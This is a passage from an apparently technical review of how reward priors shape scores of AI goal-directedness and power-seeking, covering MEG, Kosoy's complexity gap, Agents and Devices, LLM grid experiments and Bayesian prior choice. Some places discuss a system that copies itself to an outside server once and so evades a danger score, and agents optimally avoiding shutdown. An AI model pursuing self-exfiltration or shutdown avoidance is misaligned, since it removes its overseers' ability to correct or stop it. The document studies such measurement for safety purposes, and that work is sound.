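Sparse priors do worst with agents that follow rules about conduct. A reward function with k non-zero entries can penalise at most k transitions. If an environment has a hundred opportunities to lie, and each lie is a separate transition, a reward function needs at least a hundred penalties to account for an agent that never lies. Reward functions with five non-zero entries can explain the agent's honesty in at most five situations, so its honesty in the rest would count as coincidence. Bob, who refused to get out of debt by deceiving customers,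 would again look less coherent than somebody who cared only about money.

These biases matter if anyone uses the score to judge whether a system is dangerous, which Xu and Rivera hope later versions will allow. A system whose goal is to copy itself to an outside server once, and then carry on as normal, could get a low score because the goal is one-off, while a harmless program that always returns to the same idle state could get a high one. It would make sense to test any such score on one-off tasks, upkeep and rule-following before relying on it, since researchers can build all three in small environments where they know the true goal.

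### Do short-sighted policies get low scores?

A *myopic* agent, which cares only about the next moment, can be coherent without being a threat. Both papers argue that myopic policies get low scores. If they got high ones, the score would be a poor warning sign.

Suppose a policy is myopic in state s, so it takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If this action is also the best in the long run, its immediate reward must be very high. Many other policies take the same action in s, and they will also be optimal for the same reward function. These policies share the probability of being picked, so each one has a low score.

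The argument doesn't work for dense rewards. With continuous random rewards on every transition, ties have probability zero, so a given environment nearly always has exactly one optimal policy. To match it, another policy must take the right action in every state, not just in s. This is true even when one reward is very large, because an agent that can return to s then does best to return from every other state, which largely determines its actions there. For many policies to tie, most rewards must be zero and the agent must have little to gain, as when the only reward is an easily avoided penalty.

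The conclusion that myopic policies score lower can still be right for a different reason. Suppose every transition has an independent reward and the agent cares only about the next reward. In each state, all actions are equally likely to have the highest reward, so a myopic agent's policy is a random policy and its average score is exactly 1. Far-sighted agents in the two-state world average 1.34 on the same scale, which is only slightly higher.

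If rewards attach to states, the conclusion can fail. The earlier row of three states, with a self-loop in each, has 12 policies. A very patient agent always follows one of the three single-goal policies, so each of these scores 4 and the other nine score 0. A myopic agent follows one of the three only two thirds of the time, as calculated earlier, so its average score is 2.67, which is lower than the patient agent's 4 but far above the average of 1 for random policies. If every state is one step from every other, myopic and patient agents follow identical policies, and no score based on behaviour could distinguish them.

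The 2024 post also gives some experimental evidence that policies with high scores pursue distant rewards. But the researchers computed their optimal policies with γ = 0.9, so the classifier's examples of coherent behaviour were already far-sighted. Repeating the experiment with optimal policies for several discount rates would be a better test. The post lists the discount rate among the settings that could change its results.

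### Later measures

Work since 2024 has mostly kept the aim of measuring goal-directedness but dropped the random rewards. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), published at about the same time as the taxi experiments, searches for the utility function that best predicts a policy instead of sampling many. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* replaces the random rewards with a known task and judges a model against its own capabilities, so a model doesn't lose points for lacking a skill.

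This addresses a weakness that the reward-sampling scores share with other tests of behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives a recent example, in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to find its way to a goal square on a grid. The model chose the best move less often on grids that were larger or had more walls. Its goal was presumably the same each time, but a score that compares its moves with an optimal policy's would fall as the grids got harder.

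In another test, the researchers put a key on the grid although there was no door to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Some reward function with a bonus on the key's square would make these moves optimal. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the model had a second goal or was confused about the first.

The researchers therefore also examined the model's activations. From these they recovered a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and found that the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Because a move that is wrong on the real grid can be right on the model's map, comparing moves with the map gives a way to separate mistaken beliefs from missing goals. The 2024 classifiers could not do this.

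Anthropic has proposed a measure of incoherence that doesn't use a reward function. It is the share of a model's errors, over repeated attempts, that is due to random variation. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means that its errors are entirely random. Consistent errors could mean that a system is pursuing the wrong goal, but they could also come from a fixed misunderstanding.

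All three of these more recent methods start from a task the researchers chose, with a known goal or correct answer, so they don't require choosing a reward prior. But they can't replace the original score in the case it was designed for, where nobody knows what the system is trying to do.

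## Scoring a policy by the utility functions that explain it

A researcher can start with a policy and look for a utility function that explains it, instead of drawing many reward functions at random. An unrestricted search always succeeds, as the twitching creature illustrates, so every workable measure of this kind has to exclude or penalise some utility functions. These exclusions and penalties act as a reward prior, whether or not they are described as one.

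### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat something as having goals when this helps us predict what it will do. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, since the wish doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A network that plays Go is easier to predict from a goal, because "it wants to win" is very short, while a mechanical description of the network is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this comparison into a calculation.

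They consider two kinds of explanation for a sequence of actions. A *device* reacts directly to its recent inputs. An *agent* has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it, but makes a mistake with some probability at each step. Let M_g be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents under consideration, and M_d the same average over devices. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives

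P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d), where M_g = the sum over utility functions u of w_u × P(actions | u).

The weights w_u add up to 1, so they are a reward prior.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The single-goal prior gives equal weight to four utility functions, each with a reward of 1 for reaching a particular balloon and 0 for everything else. A device can respond only to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion rules. The table shows the negative logarithm of M_d and M_g, so lower numbers mean a better fit, and each point of difference changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

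| Behaviour | Devices | Agents | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The second row shows that the method can tolerate a lot of clumsiness. The balloon is hard to reach, so even a bad route to it would be an unlikely accident. The last row is less meaningful because both explanations fit the random walker poorly. Predicting each of the four moves with probability 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either explanation. The method gives a 92% probability that the random walker is a device only because it considers no other explanations.

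The result for wall-following depends on which goals are on the list. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but argue that this description loses its appeal once we see how simple the reactive rule is. They may well be right, but their calculation doesn't test this because avoiding walls isn't one of the four goals.

Another of their examples shows how much the list can matter. The triangle heads for one balloon, changes course before it arrives, and goes to another. If each agent must keep the same goal throughout, agents score 92.1 and devices 64.5 (lower is better), so the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. If agents may occasionally switch goals, their score for the same behaviour falls to 30.3, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent.

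Orseau and colleagues also describe a general version that covers every computable utility function and device. A utility function whose shortest description is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, and devices are weighted in the same way. The odds in favour of an agent then have an upper limit, because a device can consist of a planning program plus a utility function, which makes any agent also a device with an only slightly longer description.

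To avoid this, one can penalise devices for the time they take to run. But this penalty does not count the time agents spend planning, so almost everything may then look like an agent. The suggested correction is to lower the weights of utility functions, for instance to 2^−2ℓ. For a utility function 100 bits long, this reduces the odds by a factor of about 10³⁰. It is hard to justify one exponent over another, except by the wish to get sensible answers.

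### Kosoy's complexity gap

Kosoy proposes a score that compares the complexity of a policy with that of its goal, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The score of a policy π is

g(π) = the maximum over U and M of [K(π′) − K(U, M)],

where U is a utility function, M is a universal computer, and π′ is the simplest policy that achieves at least as much expected utility as π. The choice of M determines the beliefs attributed to the agent, because environments with short programs on M count as more probable.

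Suppose a policy takes 8,000 bits to describe. For some U and M that together take 1,000 bits, the simplest policy that does as well takes 5,000, so the gap is 4,000 bits. The policy's other 3,000 bits are quirks that don't help it reach the goal. A utility function that rewards whatever this policy does has to contain the policy, so it also takes about 8,000 bits to describe, and the gap is about zero. Kosoy uses this to answer an argument by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function.

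A policy therefore scores highly if it achieves a simple goal in a way that no simple policy could match. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a computable policy's score can't exceed its complexity by more than a constant, so one can think of the score as the number of bits that contribute to the policy's agency. AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run, has an infinite score because no computable policy does as well. Simple policies always score close to zero, including every policy in the two-state world and the hub environment, even those that seem to have clear goals.

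The term K(U, M) contains the reward prior. Each extra bit in the utility function's description lowers the score by one, just as it halves the function's weight under a prior of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the description length. The USS score uses the number of rewarded transitions as a rough substitute for this length, but the two can differ widely. A penalty for every lie may affect hundreds of transitions and still have a short description, so Kosoy's measure can count following such a rule as goal-directed, while a sparse prior would count it as a coincidence.

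Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Such a program would have to determine which shorter programs eventually produce the object and which run forever. The definition also requires a search over all computable utility functions, all universal computers and all policies that do at least as well.

A more basic problem is that K ignores running time. A short program can play perfect chess by searching every continuation, although it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. For the goal of winning at chess, this program is always at least as good as any real chess engine, so the gap is small for every engine, however well it plays. A commenter under Kosoy's post similarly argues that explicit optimisers, programs that search for good plans, can be very agentic and very short. Kosoy agrees that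 the definition is only a toy model, and says that a realistic one would measure complexity by computation as well as length.

A high score may also not fully determine the policy's goal. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions for which AIXI follows the same policy must be nearly equivalent. Another commenter asked about changing the value of a strange Go position from −1 to −1.01, which should not change how someone plays if they never reach that position. Kosoy replied that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested ways to repair it.

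### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues avoid measuring complexity. Their score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), expresses how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. They first need to know how an imperfect agent with that utility function would behave. For each level of expected utility, they take the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible, so that they assume nothing else about the agent. In an MDP, such a policy chooses better actions more often, and a number β determines how strongly. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches an optimal policy. The score is

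MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln P_β(action taken) − ln(1/number of actions)],

added up over all the decisions the agent makes.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor and sees cheese on the left or on the right. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The utility function is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise, so the model policy moves towards the cheese with probability

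e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

This equals 0.8 when β = ln 2, the value that best predicts the mouse's moves. The average log probability of the moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that ignores the cheese scores 0.

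Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large. Reversing their sign doesn't change it either, because β can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, though they mention that it could be given a negative score instead.

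If the utility function is unknown, the policy's score is the highest one found across a set of utility functions. In the mouse example, the only candidates are preferring the cheese, preferring its absence, and being indifferent. In larger environments, a neural network assigns a utility to each state and is trained so that these utilities predict the policy as well as possible.

They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to get from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the drop. The reward is +10 on the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

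| Policy | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal one square long | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal two squares long | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal three squares long | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal four squares long | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Optimal except for 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Optimal except for 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Optimal except for 90% random moves | 0.008 | 0.091 |

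In the first row, the true reward scores higher than the best utility found. This should be impossible if the search covers the true reward, but training a neural network doesn't always find the best solution, so the second column is only a lower bound.

In the next three rows, the true reward becomes a worse explanation, although every policy is optimal for it. With a longer goal, more policies succeed, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The best utility function found still scores highly because an optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better. The search therefore tends to attribute a sparser goal to the agent than the one it was optimising for. If Rajcic and Søgaard's tennis player always wins in under an hour, this method will tend to pick winning in under an hour as the goal,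 rather than just winning.

With 10% random moves, the gap between the columns is more than tenfold. One likely reason is that the model policy makes mistakes that lose a lot of utility less often than minor ones, while the tested policy made random moves just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Under the true reward, those risky moves look very unlike goal pursuit, but a learned utility function can give the cliff a smaller penalty and so explain them better.

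MEG doesn't weight utility functions or penalize complex ones. Its prior is the set of utility functions that the researcher chooses to search, and functions outside that set can't be used to explain a policy. Enlarging the set can raise a policy's score but never lower it, whereas in the method of Orseau and colleagues each added goal leaves less weight for the others.

MacDermott and colleagues stress that the choice of variables also matters. If the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. If the chosen variables exclude the one that the system's goal depends on, the score can be misleadingly low. They therefore recommend reading MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that those variables provide, and warn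 that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals.

### One behaviour under two sets of goals

A small calculation shows how much the set matters. In the earlier environment with ten states and no self-loops, the agent has nine options at each step. Here it starts at A and alternates between A and B.

If only single goals are allowed, with a reward of 1 at one state and 0 elsewhere, the best explanation is a goal at A or at B. A goal at A predicts every move back to A perfectly, but it predicts moves away from A no better than chance, since all nine destinations are equally good. Over a long run, MEG is half of ln 9, or 1.10 per move. If any state utilities are allowed, a reward of 1 at both A and B explains every move, and MEG is ln 9, or 2.20 per move.

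In the method of Orseau and colleagues, the choice of set can even reverse the conclusion. Assume that agents make no mistakes and that devices react only to the current state, and watch 20 moves:

- **Single goals.** Two of the ten possible goals fit, and each leaves ten moves to chance. So M_g = 2/10 × (1/9)¹⁰, or about 5.7 × 10⁻¹¹.
- **Pairs of goals.** One of the 45 possible pairs fits, and it predicts every move. So M_g = 1/45.
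- **Devices.** With the formula that Orseau and colleagues use, which averages over all possible reaction probabilities, M_d is (1/43,758)², or about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The probability that the system is an agent is about 10% with single goals and almost exactly 100% with pairs of goals. Because there are more pairs, each gets a weight of only 1/45, compared with 1/10 for each single goal. After two moves, this lower weight exactly cancels the pairs' better fit, and M_g is 1/45 for both sets. After 20 moves, the pairs fit hundreds of millions of times better.

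Allowing any utility over states still doesn't cover everything we might call purposeful. Suppose a guard patrols all ten states in a fixed order. Going from state 1 to state 2 instead of 4 suggests that state 2 is worth more than state 4, but going from state 3 to state 4 instead of 2 suggests the opposite. The best-fitting utility function values all states equally and predicts the guard's moves no better than chance, so the guard's MEG is zero. If utilities could depend on the last two states visited, the guard would get the maximum score.

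### Fixing the task for language models

The recent measures for language models mentioned earlier fix the task instead of searching for a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* defines the score as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

The difficult part is estimating what the model could do if it fully used its abilities. In one task, the model has to choose two blocks and build the tallest possible tower from them. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so measuring several times helps. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

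With five blocks, a random pair is 15 cm tall on average and the best pair is 17.5 cm. If the simulated builder reaches 17.25 cm and the model reaches 16.8 cm, the model's score is (16.8 − 15)/(17.25 − 15) = 1.8/2.25 = 0.8.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, all now far behind the best systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Most of the others clearly fell short, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Motivational prompts helped only a little.

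The drawback of fixing the task is that the score describes the model's relation to only one goal. A careless model and one pursuing a different goal can get the same low score. A high score doesn't reveal whether the model's goal is to build tall towers or to do well in tests. The researchers also note that many ethical principles require partial goal-directedness, since it is good to make money but not by fraud. On a task that rewards only profit, Bob from the earlier example would get a lower score than a swindler with the same abilities.

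In a second experiment with a useless key from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B could take either of two equally short paths to the goal, one of which had the key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Measuring accuracy on the fixed task misses this preference, because both paths are optimal. The share of optimal moves was even slightly higher than in identical grids without the key, at 76% against 74%, although the model reached the goal a little less often. A search over utility functions could detect the preference if some of them included a small bonus for the key. If we treat each run as a single choice between two paths, the MEG is about 0.06 out of a maximum of 0.69, which is weak evidence of a second goal.

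Researchers can rule out some rival goals without listing utility functions, but only goals that someone has thought to test. In the same work, they mirrored and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and the model did about equally well each time. If it had preferred moving right, for example, mirroring the grid should have changed how well it did.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this is harder for language models than for animals. Biology gives us a short list of likely goals for an animal: feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. We can usually assume it has one of these goals and infer from its actions what it believes. There is no agreed list for language models, and their beliefs are often uncertain too, so many combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same behaviour. The grid experiments remove part of this uncertainty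 by showing the model the whole grid, but someone still has to decide which goals to consider.

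## Justifying a prior over reward functions

Anyone who measures power or scores a policy has to decide which goals to consider and how much weight to give each. So far, researchers have mostly made these decisions for convenience. Statisticians and philosophers have long looked for better principles for choosing priors. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) states the aim that two people with the same information should assign the same prior probabilities. The principles proposed do not all favour the same prior over reward functions.

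### Indifference and maximum entropy

Under the *principle of indifference*, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921, we should give possibilities equal probabilities if we know of no reason to expect one more than another. Gallow's model of random desires relies on a similar idea, which Gallow considers a very natural way to spread probabilities over an agent's desires. But Gallow knows of no natural way to spread them over the decisions an agent might face.

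The principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, repeats Keynes's example of an unseen book. We have no more reason to expect a red cover than one of some other colour, so red gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue also get 1/2 each, so the total exceeds 1. Dividing the possibilities as finely as possible doesn't help, because colours form a continuous range. If equal ranges of wavelength are equally likely, equal ranges of frequency are not.

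In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz uses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. The probability that the next cube has a side below 1 cm is 1/2 if all side lengths are equally likely, but 1/8 if all volumes are equally likely.

The same ambiguity can affect predictions about an agent. Suppose that in the hub environment with ten terminal states beyond the hub, every terminal state contains a cube whose volume is the agent's reward. A patient agent can shut down or try to avoid shutdown, but the attempt fails half the time and then gives no reward. If all volumes are equally likely, the attempt is optimal with probability 45%, as calculated earlier for uniform rewards. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability is 72%. When the attempt always succeeds, the probability is 91% in both cases, as under any continuous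 i.i.d. prior.

The principle of indifference can also be applied to things other than rewards. Uniform policy sampling gives every policy equal probability, and the agent then goes to the hub half the time. If each terminal state is instead equally likely to be the best, a patient agent goes there 91% of the time. The principle gives no reason to prefer either choice.

Jaynes's more general method uses *entropy*, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

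H = −(sum of p × log p over all possibilities).

Jaynes recommends choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know. If we have no information about correlations between several quantities, this distribution makes them independent. Ramachandran and Amir use this argument to justify i.i.d. rewards. The shape of the distribution depends on what else we claim to know:

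| What we know about the rewards | Prior with the highest entropy |
|---|---|
| Each lies between −1 and 1 | Independent uniform draws |
| Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 | Independent Gaussian draws |
| Each has an average size of 1, ignoring its sign | Independent Laplace draws |
| Each is 0 or 1, and on average 1% of them are 1 | Each is 1 with probability 0.01, independently |

Maximum entropy can therefore lead to a very sparse prior as easily as to a dense one. The first three rows also assume that equal ranges of reward count equally before we use any information. Jaynes points out that continuous quantities require a measure m(x), which specifies how densely packed the possibilities are. If we know only the bounds, the resulting prior is m(x), scaled so that the total probability is 1. In the cube factory, we would still have to choose between side length and volume.

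The argument for independence applies only when we know nothing about correlations, but we usually know something about them, as with the worlds that differ only by a grain of sand.

### Changes that should make no difference

Jaynes chooses m(x) by looking for changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one, and requiring the prior to stay the same under them. For example, somebody who knows nothing about the scale of a quantity should assign the same prior whether they measure it in metres or feet.

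*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as equivalent if both lead to the same result, such as the same set of optimal policies. It calls the resulting grouping of reward functions an *invariance partition*. The groups depend on what we want to calculate, so a change to a reward function that is harmless for one purpose can matter for another.

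**Relabelling states.** If the names of states are arbitrary, swapping them should make no difference. Every i.i.d. prior over state rewards passes this test.

Suppose a modeller splits the shutdown state into two states that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Under an i.i.d. prior, the best reward from shutting down is now the larger of two independent draws. If F(x) is the probability that one draw is at most x, the probability that both are at most x is F(x)². These probabilities are equal for every x only if F(x) is always 0 or 1, which means that every state has the same fixed reward. So under any i.i.d. prior with randomness, the irrelevant split changes the distribution of the best reward from shutting down.

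Ollivier designed priors that still make sense when there are infinitely many states, which might seem to solve the problem. They scale rewards by ρ(s), each state's share of the training data. The table shows the probability that a patient agent shuts down in the hub environment with ten alternatives, if all eleven terminal states are equally common in the data before the split:

| Prior | One shutdown state | Shutdown split into two equal halves |
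|---|---|---|
| Any continuous i.i.d. prior | 9% | 17% |
| Gaussian white noise | 9% | 28% |
| Single goal, picked in proportion to ρ | 9% | 9% |

White noise does worse than an ordinary i.i.d. prior. When a state is split in half, white noise makes each half's reward more variable so that the distribution of their average stays the same. But a patient agent can settle in the better half, so it benefits from the added variability.

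The single-goal prior passes this test because, when a state is split in two, the goal is no more likely to fall on the two halves combined than on the original state. A dense prior can pass too, at least for a patient agent that can settle in any state. The modeller can give each state a weight w and draw its reward independently, so that the probability of getting at most x is F(x)^w for a common distribution function F. If a state's weight is split between two halves, the higher of their rewards has the same distribution as the original state's reward. If F is continuous, the agent settles in each state with probability equal to that state's share of the total weight. However, the modeller has to choose the weights, and they completely determine where the agent is likely to go.

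Doubling every reward changes no optimal policy, so we might want a prior that doubling also leaves unchanged, but the only such prior makes every reward zero. Under any other prior with this property, the size of the largest reward would be as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on forever, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

We can avoid this by rescaling each reward function after drawing it, for instance so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1, but then the rewards are no longer independent. Xu and Rivera justify their uniform prior on [−1, 1] by pointing out that scale doesn't affect optimal policies, but this is no reason to prefer a uniform distribution to, say, a Gaussian.

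Potential-based shaping also preserves the optimal policies. No prior over transition rewards can stay the same under every shaping, because a large enough potential can push some rewards outside any range. We could instead pick one representative from each group of reward functions that differ only by shaping. A natural choice is the one where the best action in every state has a reward of 0 and every other action has a negative reward.

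But suppose we apply the i.i.d. rule to these representatives, drawing each action's cost independently and then subtracting the lowest cost in each state. Every action in a state is equally likely to be the best, so this is uniform policy sampling. A patient agent goes to the hub 50% of the time with these i.i.d. costs, but 91% of the time with i.i.d. rewards for the original transitions. The two procedures cover the same preferences but give them different probabilities.

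*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists another way to change rewards, called *S′-redistribution*, that keeps the expected reward of each action the same. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward for reaching one state and subtracting 1 from the reward for reaching the other doesn't change the action's expected reward. If both rewards were zero, they become non-zero, so the number of non-zero rewards can change without affecting what the agent prefers.

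Rewards for impossible transitions don't matter either. With ten states, four actions and fixed outcomes, there are 400 combinations of state, action and next state, but only 40 are possible. If a sparse prior put one reward on a random combination out of the 400, that reward would have no effect 90% of the time.

Even if everyone agreed on the list of harmless changes, they might not agree on a prior. The best-known illustration is a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random chord. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we draw it:

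- It is 1/3 if we pick a point on the circle and then a random direction.
- It is 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it.
- It is 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the area of the circle.

Jaynes argued that only 1/2 is correct, because the answer shouldn't depend on the circle's orientation, size or position, and confirmed it by throwing straws at a circle on the floor. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that these three requirements can lead to any of Bertrand's answers, because their meaning depends on how we generate chords. For example, if we throw a straw, we can move the circle under it and get a new chord, but if we pick a point inside the circle, there is no straw to leave in place. Drory concludes that Jaynes's method still needs an explicit procedure for drawing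 at random.

The phrase "a random reward function" doesn't specify how the function is drawn. One could draw a number for every state, pick a goal, or draw a cost for every action, and symmetry alone doesn't determine which of these procedures to use.

### Simplicity

A third approach gives more weight to simpler reward functions. Xu and Rivera want to avoid explaining a policy with a convoluted reward function. They use sparsity as a proxy for simplicity because specifying a few rewards takes less work than specifying one for every state.

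This works if the only way to describe a reward function is to list the rewarded states. If the description can also use general rules, a dense reward function can have a shorter description than a sparse one. For example, an environment might have a million states, half of them red, with every reward either 0 or 1. The table gives rough description lengths in bits, assuming the language has a short word for red and ignoring the bits needed to state how many rewards there are.

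| Where the reward is 1 | Bits to list the states | Bits if rules are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One arbitrary state | 20 | 20 |
| Five arbitrary states | 93 | 93 |
| Every red state | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| An arbitrary half of the states | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Naming one of a million states takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Rewarding every red state is a dense goal, but it can have a shorter description than almost any single-state goal. If its description is 10 bits shorter, and each extra bit halves a reward function's probability, then it is about a thousand times as likely as the goal of reaching a given arbitrary state. A prior based on sparsity alone would give it almost no probability.

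A simplicity prior also conflicts with counting permutations. Permuting the states turns "every red state" into one of about 2^999,990 ways to choose half of the states, and nearly all of them take close to a million bits to describe. Turner and colleagues' method counts each of these equally with the red rule. A simplicity prior gives nearly all of them negligible weight, so a claim that holds for most members of an orbit may not hold for the probable ones.

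One advantage of a simplicity prior is that splitting a state into several versions matters less. A rule that rewards shutdown covers every version of it, while a rule that distinguishes between the versions takes more bits to specify and so gets less weight. This gives a defender of the power-seeking theorems a reason to treat the many states of Dreamland as nearly the same.

Favouring simplicity also lets an observer generalise from what an agent has done. Schwarz gives the example of 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. If every pattern of black and white ravens is equally likely, the chance that the other 900 are also black is 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰. Likewise, under an i.i.d. prior over rewards of 0 or 1, learning that an agent values 100 red states gives us no reason to expect it to value the next red state. Schwarz suggests restricting the principle of indifference to hypotheses that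 are equally simple and equally specific, but does not know what this would imply about the cube factory.

Simplicity depends on the language of the description. Schwarz notes that any theory can be written as a single letter in a suitably chosen language. General-purpose programming languages can disagree only by a limited amount, because a program written in one can be run in another by adding a translator. If the translators between two languages take at most 100 bits, the shortest descriptions of a reward function in those languages differ in length by at most 100 bits. But 100 bits is enough to change a reward function's probability by a factor of about 10³⁰, and it is far more than the 20 bits needed to name any state in the example.

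The choice of state description causes a similar problem. If each state comes with a colour, the red rule is short. If states have only numbers unrelated to colour, the rule has to list half a million states. Schwarz thinks there must be a privileged language for measuring simplicity but doesn't know how to define it. Schwarz also argues that anyone who believes in learning from experience faces this problem, whether or not they use description length. That is a fair defence of simplicity as a principle, but a researcher who wants to compute a number still has to choose a language.

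### Priors in inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer infers a reward function from behaviour, so a prior has to do practical work. Ramachandran and Amir assume that an agent is more likely to take an action the higher its optimal value Q*, and combine this with the prior through Bayes' theorem:

P(R | actions) is proportional to exp(α × sum of Q*(s, a)) × P(R),

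where the sum covers the observed actions and α expresses confidence in the agent's ability to choose well.

Researchers in many fields associate Gaussian priors with dense estimates and Laplace priors with sparse ones. For example, suppose an observer knows only that 2r₁ + r₂ = 1, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two states. A Gaussian prior makes large rewards disproportionately unlikely, so the most probable combination spreads the reward over both states, with r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.2. Under a Laplace prior, the probability depends only on the total size of the rewards, so the most probable combination puts all the reward on the first state, with r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.

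But this sparsity is a property of the most probable estimate, not the prior. The prior is continuous, so it almost never produces a reward of exactly zero. If the observer in the example takes the average over all combinations instead, a Laplace prior with an average reward size of 1 gives the dense estimate r₁ = 0.34 and r₂ = 0.32. Ramachandran and Amir generally prefer the average, because very different reward functions often explain the same behaviour and the most probable one may not be representative.

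They also prove that an earlier method by Ng and Russell is equivalent to finding the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, if the agent's policy is optimal and the observer knows all of it. In experiments on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, their own method, using a uniform prior, recovered both the rewards and a good policy more accurately than Ng and Russell's. However, they drew the true rewards from Gaussian distributions, so nearly all states had noticeable rewards. This may have disadvantaged Ng and Russell's method, which favours sparse explanations, and the results could have been different if only a few states had rewards.

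Their adventure-game experiment compared priors more directly. A prior that linked the rewards of neighbouring states recovered the true rewards significantly better than independent uniform or Gaussian priors did, so knowing which rewards were related helped in that case.

More data often reduces the influence of a prior, but it can't change the relative probability of reward functions that predict the same behaviour. If one of them is ten times as probable as another before the observations, it is still ten times as probable afterwards. Skalse and colleagues point out that this doesn't matter if both also lead to the same result in the intended application. It can matter if the environment changes. Suppose an agent has always lived in a building with a locked door. An observer can't learn from its behaviour what reward it would get for going through the door, so if somebody unlocks it,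 the observer's prediction depends on what the prior implies about that reward.

### What mixing priors leaves open

If no single prior is convincing, a designer can combine several. Ollivier makes a practical case for this in zero-shot reinforcement learning. An agent's average performance under a mixture is the weighted average of its performance under each prior, so the designer can train a single agent by picking a prior at random at each step. Ollivier also expects mixing to reduce the problem of narrow features, but says it is unclear by how much.

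This is a good argument for training an agent that has to handle unknown tasks, since leaving out a type of task could badly hurt its performance. It is weaker for estimating a probability, because the estimate can depend heavily on how the priors are weighted. In the earlier example with ten alternatives and a 50% risk of failure, trying to avoid shutdown is strictly better in 45% of draws from the uniform prior and 9.5% of draws from the sparse one. Giving the uniform prior a weight of 10%, 50% or 90% leads to an overall figure of 13%, 27% or 42%. Weighting the priors equally would apply the principle of indifference again, and the result would depend on which priors the researcher happened to list. Adding a second dense prior, for example, would raise the total weight of dense rewards from a half to two thirds.

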